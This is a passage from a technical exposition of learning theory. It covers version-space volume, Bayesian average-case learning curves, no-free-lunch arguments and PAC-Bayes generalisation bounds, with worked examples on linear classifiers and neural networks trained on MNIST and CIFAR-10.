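For a large network nobody can list the errors of all weight settings, so Martinetz and colleagues assume a form for the density. It rises from zero at $E_{\min}$, peaks near chance level and falls to zero at error 1:

$$D(E) \propto (E-E_{\min})^{\alpha-1}(1-E)^{\beta-1} .$$

This is a beta distribution stretched over the interval from $E_{\min}$ to 1. Reweighting it by $(1-E)^n$ simply replaces $\beta$ by $\beta+n$, so the mean has a closed form:

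$$\langle E_n\rangle = E_{\min} + \frac{E_0-E_{\min}}{1+n/\eta}, \qquad \eta = \alpha+\beta .$$

Here $E_0$ is the error with no training data. The scale $\eta$ is the number of examples needed to bring the error halfway from $E_0$ to $E_{\min}$.

To test the curve, they trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's photographs. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet101, and on CIFAR-10 also two fully connected networks, MLP3 and MLP8, with three and eight layers. Training sets ranged from 10 images to the full set. For each size they trained 50 networks to zero training error, from different starting weights and on different samples. They did not add altered copies of the images or penalise large weights. They set $E_0$ to 0.9, the chance error with ten classes, and fitted the other two parameters to the mean test errors. The last column below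 gives the curve's value for the full training set (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10).

| Data and network | Weights (millions) | $E_{\min}$ | $\eta$ | Error on full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 11.2 | 0.0035 | 65 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet101 | 42.5 | 0.003 | 60 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 11.2 | 0.095 | 4,000 | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 42.5 | 0.067 | 3,700 | 12.4% |
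| CIFAR-10, MLP3 | 12.8 | 0.363 | 4,700 | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP8 | 40.5 | 0.360 | 6,000 | 41.8% |

For ResNet18 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for example, the curve gives an error of $0.095 + 0.805/3.5 = 0.325$, or 32.5%. For the full set it gives 15.5%, close to the 15.2% that Liu and colleagues measured when they trained the same type of network from random weights with plain gradient descent.

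Nearly quadrupling the number of weights in the ResNets did not slow learning, and the scale $\eta$ fell slightly. In the fully connected networks, $\eta$ rose from 4,700 to 6,000. Size alone therefore doesn't determine $\eta$. The theory allows for this but doesn't predict whether $\eta$ will rise or fall.

The curve fits well overall, but less well for small training sets and for the fully connected networks. With few CIFAR-10 training images, the actual errors are lower than the curve predicts. Martinetz and colleagues suggest that the true density has a more complicated shape, that placing its upper end at 1 matters most when $n$ is small, and that the annealed step may be less accurate when $n$ is small. The last explanation does not hold in general, because in the plane the step is exact for one example and becomes less accurate with more examples.

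### Why a good fit does not measure the density

The measured errors come from training, and the formula describes random perfect fits. Even an exact match between the two would not establish that the fitted density is the real one. In the plane, consider a learner that always outputs the midpoint of the version space. Its error is $|a-b|/2$, which averages $s/4$ for a given $s$, so its mean error is

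$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)} .$$

This is exactly the beta model's curve with $E_{\min} = 0$, $E_0 = 1/2$ and $\eta = 1$. The corresponding density has $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, with most of its mass near errors 0 and 1, whereas the true density is flat. The model fits the curve perfectly but gives the wrong density because this learner doesn't choose at random.

Trained networks may also differ from classifiers chosen at random among those that fit the training data. Martinetz and colleagues changed the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data with the size of the training set, so the training procedure varied along the learning curve.

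$E_{\min}$ is defined as the lowest error that any setting of the weights achieves, but the fitted value for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 9.5%, is too high. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to an error of 5.3% using random crops and flips and a penalty on large weights. Weight settings with such low error may take up too little volume to affect the curve at these training-set sizes. The fitted $E_{\min}$ is better read as an extrapolation of the curve than as a property of the class.

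The fit can be tested further, because its values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (about 58 and 7 for ResNet18 on MNIST) also determine how widely the errors of untrained networks should scatter. The standard deviation should be about 3.7 percentage points on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Measuring the errors of untrained networks would check these predictions, though it would test the fitted density only near chance level. But the learning curve at 10,000 images depends on the density below 32.5% error on CIFAR-10. According to the fit, this region holds less than $10^{-1500}$ of the prior, so no feasible number of random draws would reach it.

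### Random labels

If the labels are random, every classifier has chance error, so the density is concentrated at a single point, 0.5 for two equally likely classes and 0.9 for ten. Reweighting the density does not move this point, so the predicted error stays at chance for every $n$. The annealed step is exact here because all perfect fits to all training sets have the same error.

A network that can memorise both real and random labels has the same weights and the same prior in both cases, so in this theory only the density can explain why it generalises with real labels and not with random ones. The fitted curve indicates how much the two cases would have to differ. For ResNet18 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it implies a mean volume of about $10^{-3300}$ with the real labels, whereas the mean volume with random labels is $10^{-10{,}000}$.

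## What changes if the target is drawn from the prior?

The density over error $D(E)$ depends on the teacher, so a learner that does not know the teacher cannot compute it. Haussler and colleagues (1994) instead average over teachers drawn at random from the same prior $P$ that the learner uses. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues had announced the main results, mostly without proofs, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* (1991).

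Practitioners had complained that VC bounds require far too many examples. The 1994 paper attributes this to the bounds assuming the hardest target, the hardest input distribution and the worst classifier that fits the data perfectly. Averaging over targets removes the first assumption, and analysing particular learners removes the third. The second mostly disappears too, because many of the results hold for any fixed sequence of inputs and so need no input distribution.

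### What one label does to the volume

Let $V_n$ be the volume of the version space after $n$ labels. The next label removes every hypothesis that disagrees with it and leaves the fraction

$$\chi_{n+1} = \frac{V_{n+1}}{V_n},$$

which Haussler and colleagues call the *volume ratio*. The Gibbs learner picks a random member of the version space, so it predicts the next label correctly with probability $\chi_{n+1}$ and errs with probability $1-\chi_{n+1}$. The *information gain* from the label is $-\log\chi_{n+1}$. It is zero if all the perfect fits agree on the label, and one bit if the label halves the volume.

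The argument so far holds for any teacher. If the teacher is drawn from the prior, then given the labels, it is also a random member of the version space. Suppose a share $p$ of the version space labels the next input $+1$. The true label is then $+1$ with probability $p$, which leaves $\chi = p$, and $-1$ with probability $1-p$, which leaves $\chi = 1-p$. Averaging over the two cases gives the Gibbs learner's mean error and the mean information gain. We can compare these with the *Bayes-optimal vote*, which predicts the label given by the larger share of the version space.

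| Quantity | Mean for a given $p$ |
|---|---|
| Error of the vote | $\min(p,\,1-p)$ |
| Error of the Gibbs learner | $2p(1-p)$ |
| Information gain | $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ |

No learner has a lower average error than the majority vote when the target is drawn from the prior. But the vote is not always a member of $H$, since the majority can agree with different hypotheses on different inputs.

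If we measure information in bits, each row is at most the next one, provided we halve the last. Averaging over $p$ preserves the order, so

$$\langle\text{vote error}\rangle \;\le\; \langle 1-\chi\rangle \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\langle -\log_2\chi\rangle .$$

$2p(1-p)$ is never more than twice $\min(p,1-p)$, so a perfect fit chosen at random has at most twice the expected error of the best possible learner.

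The vote's mean error also has a lower limit, which is the value of $p$ between 0 and 1/2 whose binary entropy equals the mean information gain. The upper and lower limits are equal when the gain is zero or one bit. In between, the ratio of the upper limit to the lower grows only logarithmically as the gain gets smaller.

### The three quantities in the plane

In the running example, every teacher has the same learning curve by symmetry, so averaging over teachers changes nothing. After at least one example, the version space is an interval of length $s = a+b$, measured in units of error. The next input splits this interval with probability $s$. When it does, the split point is uniformly distributed along the interval, so $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise, all the perfect fits agree on the input's label, so they make no error and the label adds no information.

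For uniform $p$, the three rows of the table average 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 (the last in natural units, or nats). The mean of $s$ is $2/(n+1)$, which gives

$$\text{vote: } \frac{1}{2(n+1)}, \qquad \text{Gibbs: } \frac{2}{3(n+1)}, \qquad \text{information: } \frac{1}{n+1}\ \text{nats}.$$

The Gibbs error matches the earlier direct calculation. The majority vote classifies inputs the same way as the arrow at the midpoint of the interval, because whenever an input splits the interval, the midpoint lies in the larger part.

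With four examples, the vote has an error rate of 10% and the Gibbs learner 13.3%. The information gain is 0.2 nats, or 0.289 bits, so the theorem bounds both errors between 5.0% and 14.4%. The upper bound is only 8% above the Gibbs learner's error, and this ratio is the same for every $n \geq 1$.

The vote's advantage is slightly larger in high dimensions. For arrows in $d$ dimensions with uniform directions, Haussler and colleagues give an error of $0.44d/n$ for the vote and $0.62d/n$ for the Gibbs learner when $n$ is much larger than $d$ and both are large. The Gibbs learner's error is about $\sqrt2$ times the vote's, compared with 4/3 times in the plane.

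### Adding up the mistakes

Suppose the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The volume ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up to the total loss of log volume:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2\chi_i = \log_2\frac{1}{V_n}.$$

The Gibbs learner's average number of mistakes in the first $n$ predictions is therefore at most $\tfrac12\langle\log_2(1/V_n)\rangle$. In the plane, the first label gives $\ln 2$ nats, and the $i$-th label gives $1/i$ nats on average for $i \ge 2$. The total for 100 labels is 7.04 bits, so the bound is 3.52 mistakes. The actual averages are 3.29 for the Gibbs learner and 2.59 for the vote.

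This sum provides the link to the VC dimension. The $n$ inputs divide the class into cells, one for each labelling that $H$ can produce. The teacher lies in a given cell with probability equal to the cell's volume, so the mean of $\log_2(1/V_n)$ is the entropy of this division. Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, and the growth function $\Pi(n)$ limits that number. Hence

$$\langle\text{mistakes}\rangle \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\Pi(n) \;\le\; \frac d2\,\log_2\frac{en}{d}$$

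for $n$ larger than the VC dimension $d$. For 100 labels in the plane, the 200 arcs give a limit of 3.82 mistakes, and the cruder formula with $d=2$ gives 7.1. Both limits hold for every prior, as long as the teacher really comes from it.

Haussler and colleagues get from the total to a single prediction by showing that, with independent inputs, the mean information gain never rises from one example to the next. If we take two inputs in random order, knowing the label of one can only reduce the average uncertainty about the other. The mean gain from the $n$-th label is therefore at most the average over the first $n$. This leaves a logarithmic factor, but a different argument removes it and shows that the mean error on the $n$-th label is at most $d/n$ for the vote and $2d/n$ for the Gibbs learner. In the plane these limits are $2/n$ and $4/n$, while the exact values are $1/(2n)$ and $2/(3n)$.

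A suitable prior can even make up for an infinite VC dimension. Suppose $H$ is a union of ever larger classes with VC dimensions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, and the prior gives them weights $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$. The average number of mistakes is then at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{entropy}(\alpha) + \log_2(n+1)\sum_i\alpha_i d_i\Big).$$

With $d_i = i$ and $\alpha_i = 2^{-i}$, the entropy is 2 bits and the weighted dimension is 2. On average, the learner makes at most 11 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions, even though the class as a whole can fit any labels.

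### The uniform prior over all functions

Learning is impossible if the prior gives every labelling of the $N$ possible inputs the same probability. After $n$ different inputs have been labelled, $2^{N-n}$ of the $2^N$ labellings fit the data, and exactly half of these assign $+1$ to any given unseen input. So $p$ is always 1/2, each new label halves the volume, and every learner errs half the time on average on unseen inputs, however many labels it has fitted.

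Each label also yields one full bit, the most a label can provide on average, but that bit describes only its own input. A low mean information gain limits the error because it indicates that the earlier labels already predict the next one.

The finite-class bound still holds here, but only because the classifier has memorised the labels of nearly all the inputs. With 1,024 possible inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires 7,128 examples. If all inputs are equally likely, a training set of that size is missing only about one of them on average.

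Even a non-uniform prior can prevent learning. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (*Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, 1995) assume a correct prior and measure error only on inputs outside the training set. For noiseless binary labels and equally likely inputs, they identify exactly the priors under which the vote never improves. Each of these priors has a central function, and changing a labelling to disagree with that function on an additional input never makes the labelling more probable.

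For example, a prior might be uniform over all functions that differ from "always yes" on at most a tenth of the inputs. The vote on unseen inputs can then always be "yes". Its error starts at about 10% and stays there as data arrive.

### Before and after a hypothesis survives

The finite-class bound and the Bayesian result answer different questions. The bound fixes the teacher $f$ and limits the probability, over training sets, that any bad hypothesis survives. The Bayesian result takes the training set as given and concerns a hypothesis that has already survived. For a random perfect fit $h$ and a new input $x$,

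$$\Pr[\,h(x)\neq f(x) \mid S, x\,] = 2p(1-p),$$

where the probability covers both the choice of $h$ and the remaining uncertainty about the teacher.

The probability that a bad perfect fit appears can be tiny even when a perfect fit, if one appears, is very likely to be bad. For a class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, 169 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose the teacher labels each of an enormous number of inputs by coin toss. A given hypothesis fits 169 different inputs with probability $2^{-169}$, so the probability that at least one hypothesis fits is at most $2^{-149}$. Bad perfect fits almost never appear, as the bound requires, but if a perfect fit appears, its error on new inputs is still about one half.

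David Wolpert, a co-author of the 1995 paper on off-training-set error, based a wider criticism on this gap. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) concludes that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together justify confidence in a low error on unseen inputs. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, had proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot connect training error to error on unseen inputs. Anyone who relies on a network trained to fit data is implicitly making an assumption about the physical world.

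The 1996 paper also shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms there are as many teachers for which the first does better on unseen inputs as teachers for which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation and the other picks the method with the largest cross-validation error. The abstract of Wolpert's 1995 working paper adds that cross-validation may still have better worst-case properties.

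Part of the criticism is that true error includes inputs the learner has already seen, so memorising them lowers it. If a classifier $h$ fits the training data perfectly and the training inputs have total probability $m$, all its mistakes fall on the remaining $1-m$, and its error on unseen inputs is $e(h)/(1-m)$. The two errors are almost equal when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples and none is common. In the case with 1,024 inputs and 7,128 examples, they can differ enormously.

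The two statements no longer differ if the teacher always belongs to $H$. A perfect fit then always exists, so conditioning on its existence changes nothing. The learner's output is bad with probability at most $\delta$ for every teacher in $H$, and therefore for a teacher drawn from any distribution over $H$. Given the data, the probability of a bad output may exceed $\delta$ for some training sets, but its average over training sets is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this probability can exceed 50% on at most one training set in ten.

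We don't need to be certain that the teacher belongs to the hypothesis class. Suppose there is one chance in a million that it belongs to the class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, and that otherwise the labels are coin tosses. A perfect fit to 169 examples is so improbable under coin tosses that seeing one lowers the probability of coin tosses to below one in $10^{38}$. The fit is then very strong evidence that the teacher belongs to the class, but only because the prior gave that possibility some weight.

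With 1,024 inputs, the uniform prior over all functions puts about 99.9% of its mass on teachers that label between 45% and 55% of the inputs "yes". Even after 100 "yes" labels in a row, it gives the next label only an even chance of being "yes". The usual objection is that such a prior is unrealistic. Barnard (2011), in *Determination and the no-free-lunch paradox*, goes further and argues that it is at odds with supervised learning in principle. This is a reply to the suggestion that treating all functions equally is neutral, but Wolpert is still right that some assumption is needed.

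### When the teacher is atypical

The Bayesian averages weight each teacher by its prior probability, so they can be badly wrong for a rare one. Suppose the prior gives 60% to "always yes", 39% to "always no" and 1% to a rule that labels two thirds of the inputs "yes". If the rare rule is the teacher, the vote is initially "yes" for every input, with an error of 1/3. After one example, its mean error rises to 4/9, because there is a 1/3 chance that the label is "no", which switches the vote to "no" for every input and raises the error to 2/3.

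After that "no" label, the learner would calculate an error of about 1.7%, since "always no" now has 97.5% of the remaining probability, but the actual error is 67%. More data help in this case. With two examples the mean error is 2/9, and once both labels have appeared, only the true rule is left. Grossman and colleagues note, however, that for a fixed teacher the vote's error on unseen inputs can increase with training set size even when inputs are equally likely.

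Haussler and colleagues also calculate the effect of a wrong prior. Since $1-\chi \le -\ln\chi$, the Gibbs learner's expected number of mistakes is at most $\ln(1/V_n)$ for any fixed sequence of inputs and any teacher. If the teacher is drawn from a prior $Q$ while the learner uses $P$, the average of this bound is the entropy of the labellings under $Q$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to $P$, which measures how much less probable $P$ makes the labels that $Q$ typically produces.

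A large penalty does not always mean many mistakes. For example, under a uniform prior on the monotone conjunctions of 1,000 variables, the teacher that always answers "yes" has prior probability $2^{-1000}$, and the upper limit on total mistakes approaches 693. But on random inputs the Gibbs learner makes only about nine mistakes in total, if it draws a new perfect fit for each prediction. The first label alone removes all but about one part in $2^{500}$ of the volume, but the learner can make at most one mistake in predicting it.

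The structure of the class limits how much a wrong prior can increase the error. In the plane, even the worst perfect fit has a mean error of $1.5/(n+1)$, so the wrong prior can raise the Gibbs learner's error by a factor of at most 2.25. More generally, Haussler and colleagues prove that for every teacher in $H$, any learner that outputs a perfect fit from $H$ has a mean error of at most about $(d/n)\ln(n/d)$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. For a finite class, the bound is $(\ln|H|+1)/n$.

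If a class can memorise the training set, fitting the data perfectly does not guarantee low error on unseen inputs, even when the target is simple. For example, if a Gibbs learner uses the uniform prior over all functions and the target labels every input "yes", the learner still errs on half of the unseen inputs on average.

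## What can be guaranteed when the prior may be wrong?

*PAC-Bayes bounds* hold for any prior and any teacher, even if the teacher does not come from the learner's prior. A poor prior makes the bounds weak, but they remain valid.

McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved a bound of this kind for sets of perfect fits. Fix a prior $P$ before the data arrive. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every set $U$ of perfect fits with positive prior mass satisfies

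$$\text{average error in } U \;\le\; \frac1n\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac1\delta + 2\ln n + 1\right).$$

If $U$ is the whole version space, the left side is the Gibbs learner's average error and the main term on the right is $\ln(1/V(S))/n$. The right side contains nothing about the teacher or the input distribution. For a finite class with a uniform prior and a single perfect fit, $\ln(1/V(S))$ equals $\ln|H|$, as in the finite-class bound.

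### A direct proof for perfect fits

Perfect fits allow a shorter proof and a slightly better bound. Give each hypothesis $h$ the score $(1-e(h))^{-n}$ if it fits the training set and zero if it does not. It fits with probability $(1-e(h))^n$, so its average score over training sets is exactly 1 (or 0 if its error is 1). The average over both the prior and the training set is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

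$$\int_{\text{perfect fits}} (1-e(h))^{-n}\,dP(h) \;\le\; \frac1\delta .$$

Dividing by $V(S)$ turns the left side into the Gibbs learner's average of $(1-e)^{-n}$. This function is convex in $e$, so its average is at least its value at the average error. Hence

$$\text{average error} \;\le\; 1-\big(\delta\,V(S)\big)^{1/n} \;\le\; \frac1n\left(\ln\frac1{V(S)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The same steps work for any set $U$ of perfect fits, with $P(U)$ in place of $V(S)$. There is no $\ln n$ term because the average score is at most 1. Bounds that also cover hypotheses with training mistakes use a different score, whose average can grow with $n$. Recent work bounds that average by $2\sqrt n$, using a result from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.

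In the running example with 100 training examples, a volume of $1/101$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the direct bound is 7.3% and the 1998 bound is 17.8%. Both are loose, since the true average error for that volume is 0.66%. But the direct bound is almost exact for the uniform prior over all functions on a very large set of inputs. With this prior, $V(S) = 2^{-n}$, so 100 examples give a bound of 51.5%, while the error on unseen inputs is 50%.

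In the earlier example of a rare teacher, the Bayesian calculation gives an error of 1.7%, but the actual error is 67%. The PAC-Bayes bound of 98% is correct but too loose to be useful.

### Learners other than the Gibbs learner

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, extends the theorem to a learner that chooses its hypothesis from any distribution $Q$, including one that depends on the data. In place of $\ln(1/P(U))$ the bound has the Kullback–Leibler divergence

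$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \text{average over } Q \text{ of } \ln\frac{dQ}{dP}.$$

The Gibbs learner's distribution $P_S$ is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled, so its density relative to the prior is $1/V(S)$ on every perfect fit. The log of this density is constant over the version space, so the KL divergence of $P_S$ from the prior is exactly $-\ln V(S)$. The volume bound is therefore the PAC-Bayes bound applied to $P_S$.

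For any other learner that always fits the data,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ln\frac1{V(S)} + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S).$$

The Gibbs learner thus has the smallest divergence of any learner that fits the training data perfectly, and any other such learner adds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)/n$ to the bound. With 10,000 examples, a learner that picks at random from a millionth of the version space adds only 0.14 percentage points. But a deterministic learner with a continuous prior has infinite divergence, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

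### An average and a single draw

A user normally trains one network and keeps it, so a bound on the average error may not be enough. Buzaglo and colleagues compare it with a guarantee for a single draw, which takes about $1/\delta$ times as many examples if we derive it from the average by Markov's inequality. (Their comparison states that the divergence is at least $-\ln\tilde p$. It is at most that, because the flawless hypotheses always survive.)

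In the disc with two empty sectors, where the flawless mass is 0.01, 76 examples lower the bound on the average error to 10% at $\delta = 0.05$. If we know only the average error, it must be below 0.5% for us to conclude that 95% of the perfect fits have an error below 10%, and that takes 1,521 examples.

The score inequality avoids this drawback. It limits the average score, $(1-e)^{-n}$, which grows so fast with $e$ that even a small share of bad fits would push the average above the limit. Every perfect fit with error at least $\varepsilon$ has a score of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^{-n}$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed-volume bound on the bad share, $(1-\varepsilon)^n/(\delta\,V(S))$, holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. We can therefore choose the threshold after measuring the volume, without weakening the bound. In the disc, this gives the 95% guarantee with 106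 examples, the same number as the mean-ratio bound.

For a single draw, we can count bad luck in the data and in the choice of hypothesis together. The average of $V(S)(1-e)^{-n}$ over both is at most 1, because the Gibbs learner chooses each perfect fit with density $1/V(S)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw, therefore,

$$-\ln(1-e) \;\le\; \frac1n\left(\ln\frac1{V(S)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

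In the running example this again gives 7.3%, compared with 11.5% from Blanchard and Fleuret's bound, so the extra $\ln n$ in that bound is unnecessary for a Gibbs learner. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* has a similar theorem with separate confidence parameters for the training set and the draw, and the score inequality removes the $\ln n$ from that theorem too.

### Targets with zero volume

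None of this requires the target itself to have positive prior probability, but to predict the bound before seeing data we need a lower limit on $V(S)$. Hypotheses very close to the target can supply one. Let $G(\eta)$ be the prior mass of the ball of hypotheses with true error at most $\eta$. Each of them misclassifies at least one of the $n$ examples with probability at most $n\eta$. If $\eta = \delta/(2n)$, the data remove on average at most a fraction $\delta/2$ of the ball. By Markov's inequality, they remove more than half of it with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

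$$V(S) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,G\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2n}\right).$$

Suppose $G(\eta) = c\,\eta^d$ for small $\eta$, as in a class with $d$ parameters whose error grows in proportion to the distance from the target. Combining the two inequalities gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\text{average error} \;\le\; \frac1n\left(d\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}+\ln\frac2c+\ln\frac1\delta\right),$$

which is about $d\ln(n)/n$ for large $n$. In the plane $c = d = 1$. With 100 examples and a total failure probability of 5%, this argument bounds the average error by 12.5% before we see any data, compared with 7.3% from a typical observed volume.

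The argument works only if extremely accurate classifiers exist. With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the ball contains only classifiers that err on fewer than about one image in two million. Real data may allow no such classifier, in which case only the observed volume can give a guarantee.

The exact error in the plane falls as $1/n$, so the factor $\ln n$ overstates it. The factor comes from $\ln(1/V(S))$, which itself grows like $\ln n$ there, and not from the small ball. Since $\ln(1/V(S))$ is the total information gained from all $n$ labels, dividing it by $n$ gives the average gain per label, which is larger than the gain from the latest label.

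Olivier Catoni's technique of *localisation* can remove the logarithm. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, writes that the research community missed a simplified version of it and later rediscovered it as "mutual information bounds". For perfect fits, we can apply the idea by using $P$ reweighted by $(1-e)^{n/2}$ as the prior in the proof. Nobody can compute this prior, but it doesn't depend on the training set, so the theorem allows it. With $Z = \int_0^1(1-E)^{n/2}D(E)\,dE$, the bound for the original Gibbs learner becomes

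$$\text{average error} \;\le\; \frac2n\left(\ln\frac{Z}{V(S)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

In the plane, $Z$ is less than twice the mean volume, so for a typical training set the bound falls as $1/n$. At 100 examples the improvement is negligible, but at 10,000 the bound is 0.074% instead of 0.122%. However, $Z$ depends on the density over error, and therefore on the unknown teacher.

### Volume from a margin

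The bounds only get weaker as the volume shrinks, so any lower limit on $V(S)$ gives a valid guarantee. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 analysis relied on a ball of weights with zero training error, and the *margin* provides such a ball for a linear classifier through the origin. Let $\rho$ be the sine of the smallest angle between the separating line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) and a training input. Turning the arrow by less than this angle in any direction changes no training label, so the version space contains a cap of arrows around it.

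In the plane, the cap is the entire version space, so no volume is lost. The four training examples used earlier leave an interval of 72°. Its central arrow can turn 36° either way, so the cap covers the whole interval and has a volume of 0.2.

With uniform directions in $N$ dimensions, the cap has volume at least $\rho^{N-1}/\sqrt{2\pi N}$, so

$$\ln\frac1{V(S)} \;\le\; (N-1)\ln\frac1\rho+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi N).$$

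If there are more dimensions than examples, only the part of the arrow within the span of the training inputs affects their labels. We can then measure the margin of an arrow in that span and replace $N$ by $n$. For large $n$ the bound on the average error tends to $1-\rho$, however many dimensions there are. This is better than chance only if $\rho$ exceeds 1/2, a very wide margin that requires every input to lie more than 30° from the hyperplane.

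The cap also gives a guarantee for a single classifier, its central arrow. By symmetry, at least half of the cap classifies any given input as the central arrow does, so whenever the central arrow is wrong, at least half of the cap is wrong. The central arrow's error is therefore at most twice the cap's average error. McAllester's theorem covers every set of perfect fits, so we can apply it to the cap without drawing anything at random.

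A ball in weight space is a poor measure of volume for a neural network. Reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so a typical ball of weights has $1000!$ equivalent copies. If these copies don't overlap, counting only one adds $\ln(1000!) \approx 5{,}912$ to the divergence. With 10,000 examples, that alone raises the bound above 44%. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* proves that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them. For the Gibbs learner the two are equal, because the version space includes all the copies.

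### Volume as a marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians call $V(S)$ the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a random hypothesis from the prior produces the observed labels. For very wide networks, one can estimate it without finding a perfect fit. If the weights are random and independent, the network's outputs at the $n$ training inputs approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with correlations that depend on the architecture and the inputs. $V(S)$ is then approximately the probability that $n$ correlated Gaussian numbers all have the right signs.

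A linear classifier with Gaussian weights in the plane shows how the data affect this probability. If two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$ have the same label, the volume is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. For inputs 10° apart, the volume is 0.47 if their labels match and 0.03 if they differ. The volume is therefore larger when similar inputs share labels than when labels are random.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses this Gaussian approximation to calculate PAC-Bayes bounds for several common architectures and datasets. It reports that the approximation reproduces the marginal likelihoods of finite-width networks well, and that the bounds are relatively tight and follow the real error.

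With 10,000 examples, a volume estimate that is wrong by a factor of $10^{40}$ changes the error bound by less than one percentage point. A bound of 10% requires a volume of about $10^{-456}$, compared with an average of $10^{-3010}$ for random labels. The bound is guaranteed, however, only if the estimate is a proven lower limit on the volume, which the Gaussian approximation is not.

### Learning at low temperature

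Practical sampling methods rarely produce exact draws from the version space. Many try to sample from the *Gibbs posterior*, which allows training mistakes but penalises them. It weights each hypothesis by its prior density times $e^{-\beta\hat e(h)}$, where $\hat e(h)$ is the training error and $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution approaches that of the Gibbs learner, provided the version space has positive volume.

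Most earlier bounds for this posterior were of order $\beta/n$ or its square root. They hold equally for random labels, so they cannot be informative once $\beta$ exceeds $n$. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives a single-draw bound that uses the data. Let $M(r)$ be the prior mass of hypotheses with training error at most $r$, and let $h$ be the hypothesis drawn. The bound replaces the divergence by

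$$\Lambda = \inf_r\left[\beta r+\ln\frac{1}{M(\hat e(h)+r)}\right].$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a score, as before, and then bounds the posterior's normalising constant from below by counting only hypotheses whose training error is at most $\hat e(h)+r$. Setting $r=1$ gives $\Lambda \le \beta$, the old kind of bound. Setting $r=0$ gives $\Lambda \le \ln(1/V(S))$ at every temperature, and Maurer proves that $\Lambda$ approaches this value as $\beta$ grows. If $h$ fits perfectly and $n\ge 8$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

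$$-\ln(1-e(h)) \;\le\; \frac1n\left(\Lambda+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right).$$

This is relevant to the popular idea that wide ("flat") minima of the training error generalise better than narrow ones. A common objection is that rescaling the weights can make a wide minimum narrow without changing the function. Maurer replies that the prior must be transformed along with the weights, which leaves every prior mass unchanged. The bound also depends on the total prior mass of all the low-error regions, not the width of the one containing $h$. The bound can hold for a draw from a narrow region because such draws are rare when wide regions exist.

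For a dataset like MNIST, where 10,000 examples can give a test error of about 1%, Maurer estimates that at $\beta = 10^5$ the hypotheses with training error below 0.001 would need a prior mass of about $4\times10^{-44}$. This is a modest requirement, but we could not check it with any feasible number of random draws.

### Measuring the volume by cooling

Sampling at a series of temperatures gets around this problem. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use an identity from statistical physics. Let $Z_\beta$ be the prior average of $e^{-\beta\hat e(h)}$. The derivative of $-\ln Z_\beta$ with respect to $\beta$ is the mean training error at that temperature. Since $Z_\beta$ starts at 1 and falls to $V(S)$,

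$$\ln\frac1{V(S)} = \int_0^\infty \big(\text{mean training error at inverse temperature } \beta\big)\,d\beta .$$

The negative log of the volume is therefore the area under the curve of training error against $\beta$, which we can estimate from training errors alone. With a uniform prior over all labellings, each example is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta/n})$, so the area is $n\ln2$, which matches the volume of $2^{-n}$. When the training error falls quickly as $\beta$ rises, the area is smaller and the guarantee is better, even if real and random labels can both be fitted with almost no training mistakes.

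Maurer and colleagues tested this on a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units, trained on 8,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent. With the true labels, the training error fell from 50% to 17% at $\beta = 500$ and to 10% at $\beta = 1{,}000$. Under a uniform prior over labellings, it would have fallen only to 48% and 47%. The comparison is rough, because they sampled using a smoother loss in place of the error rate.

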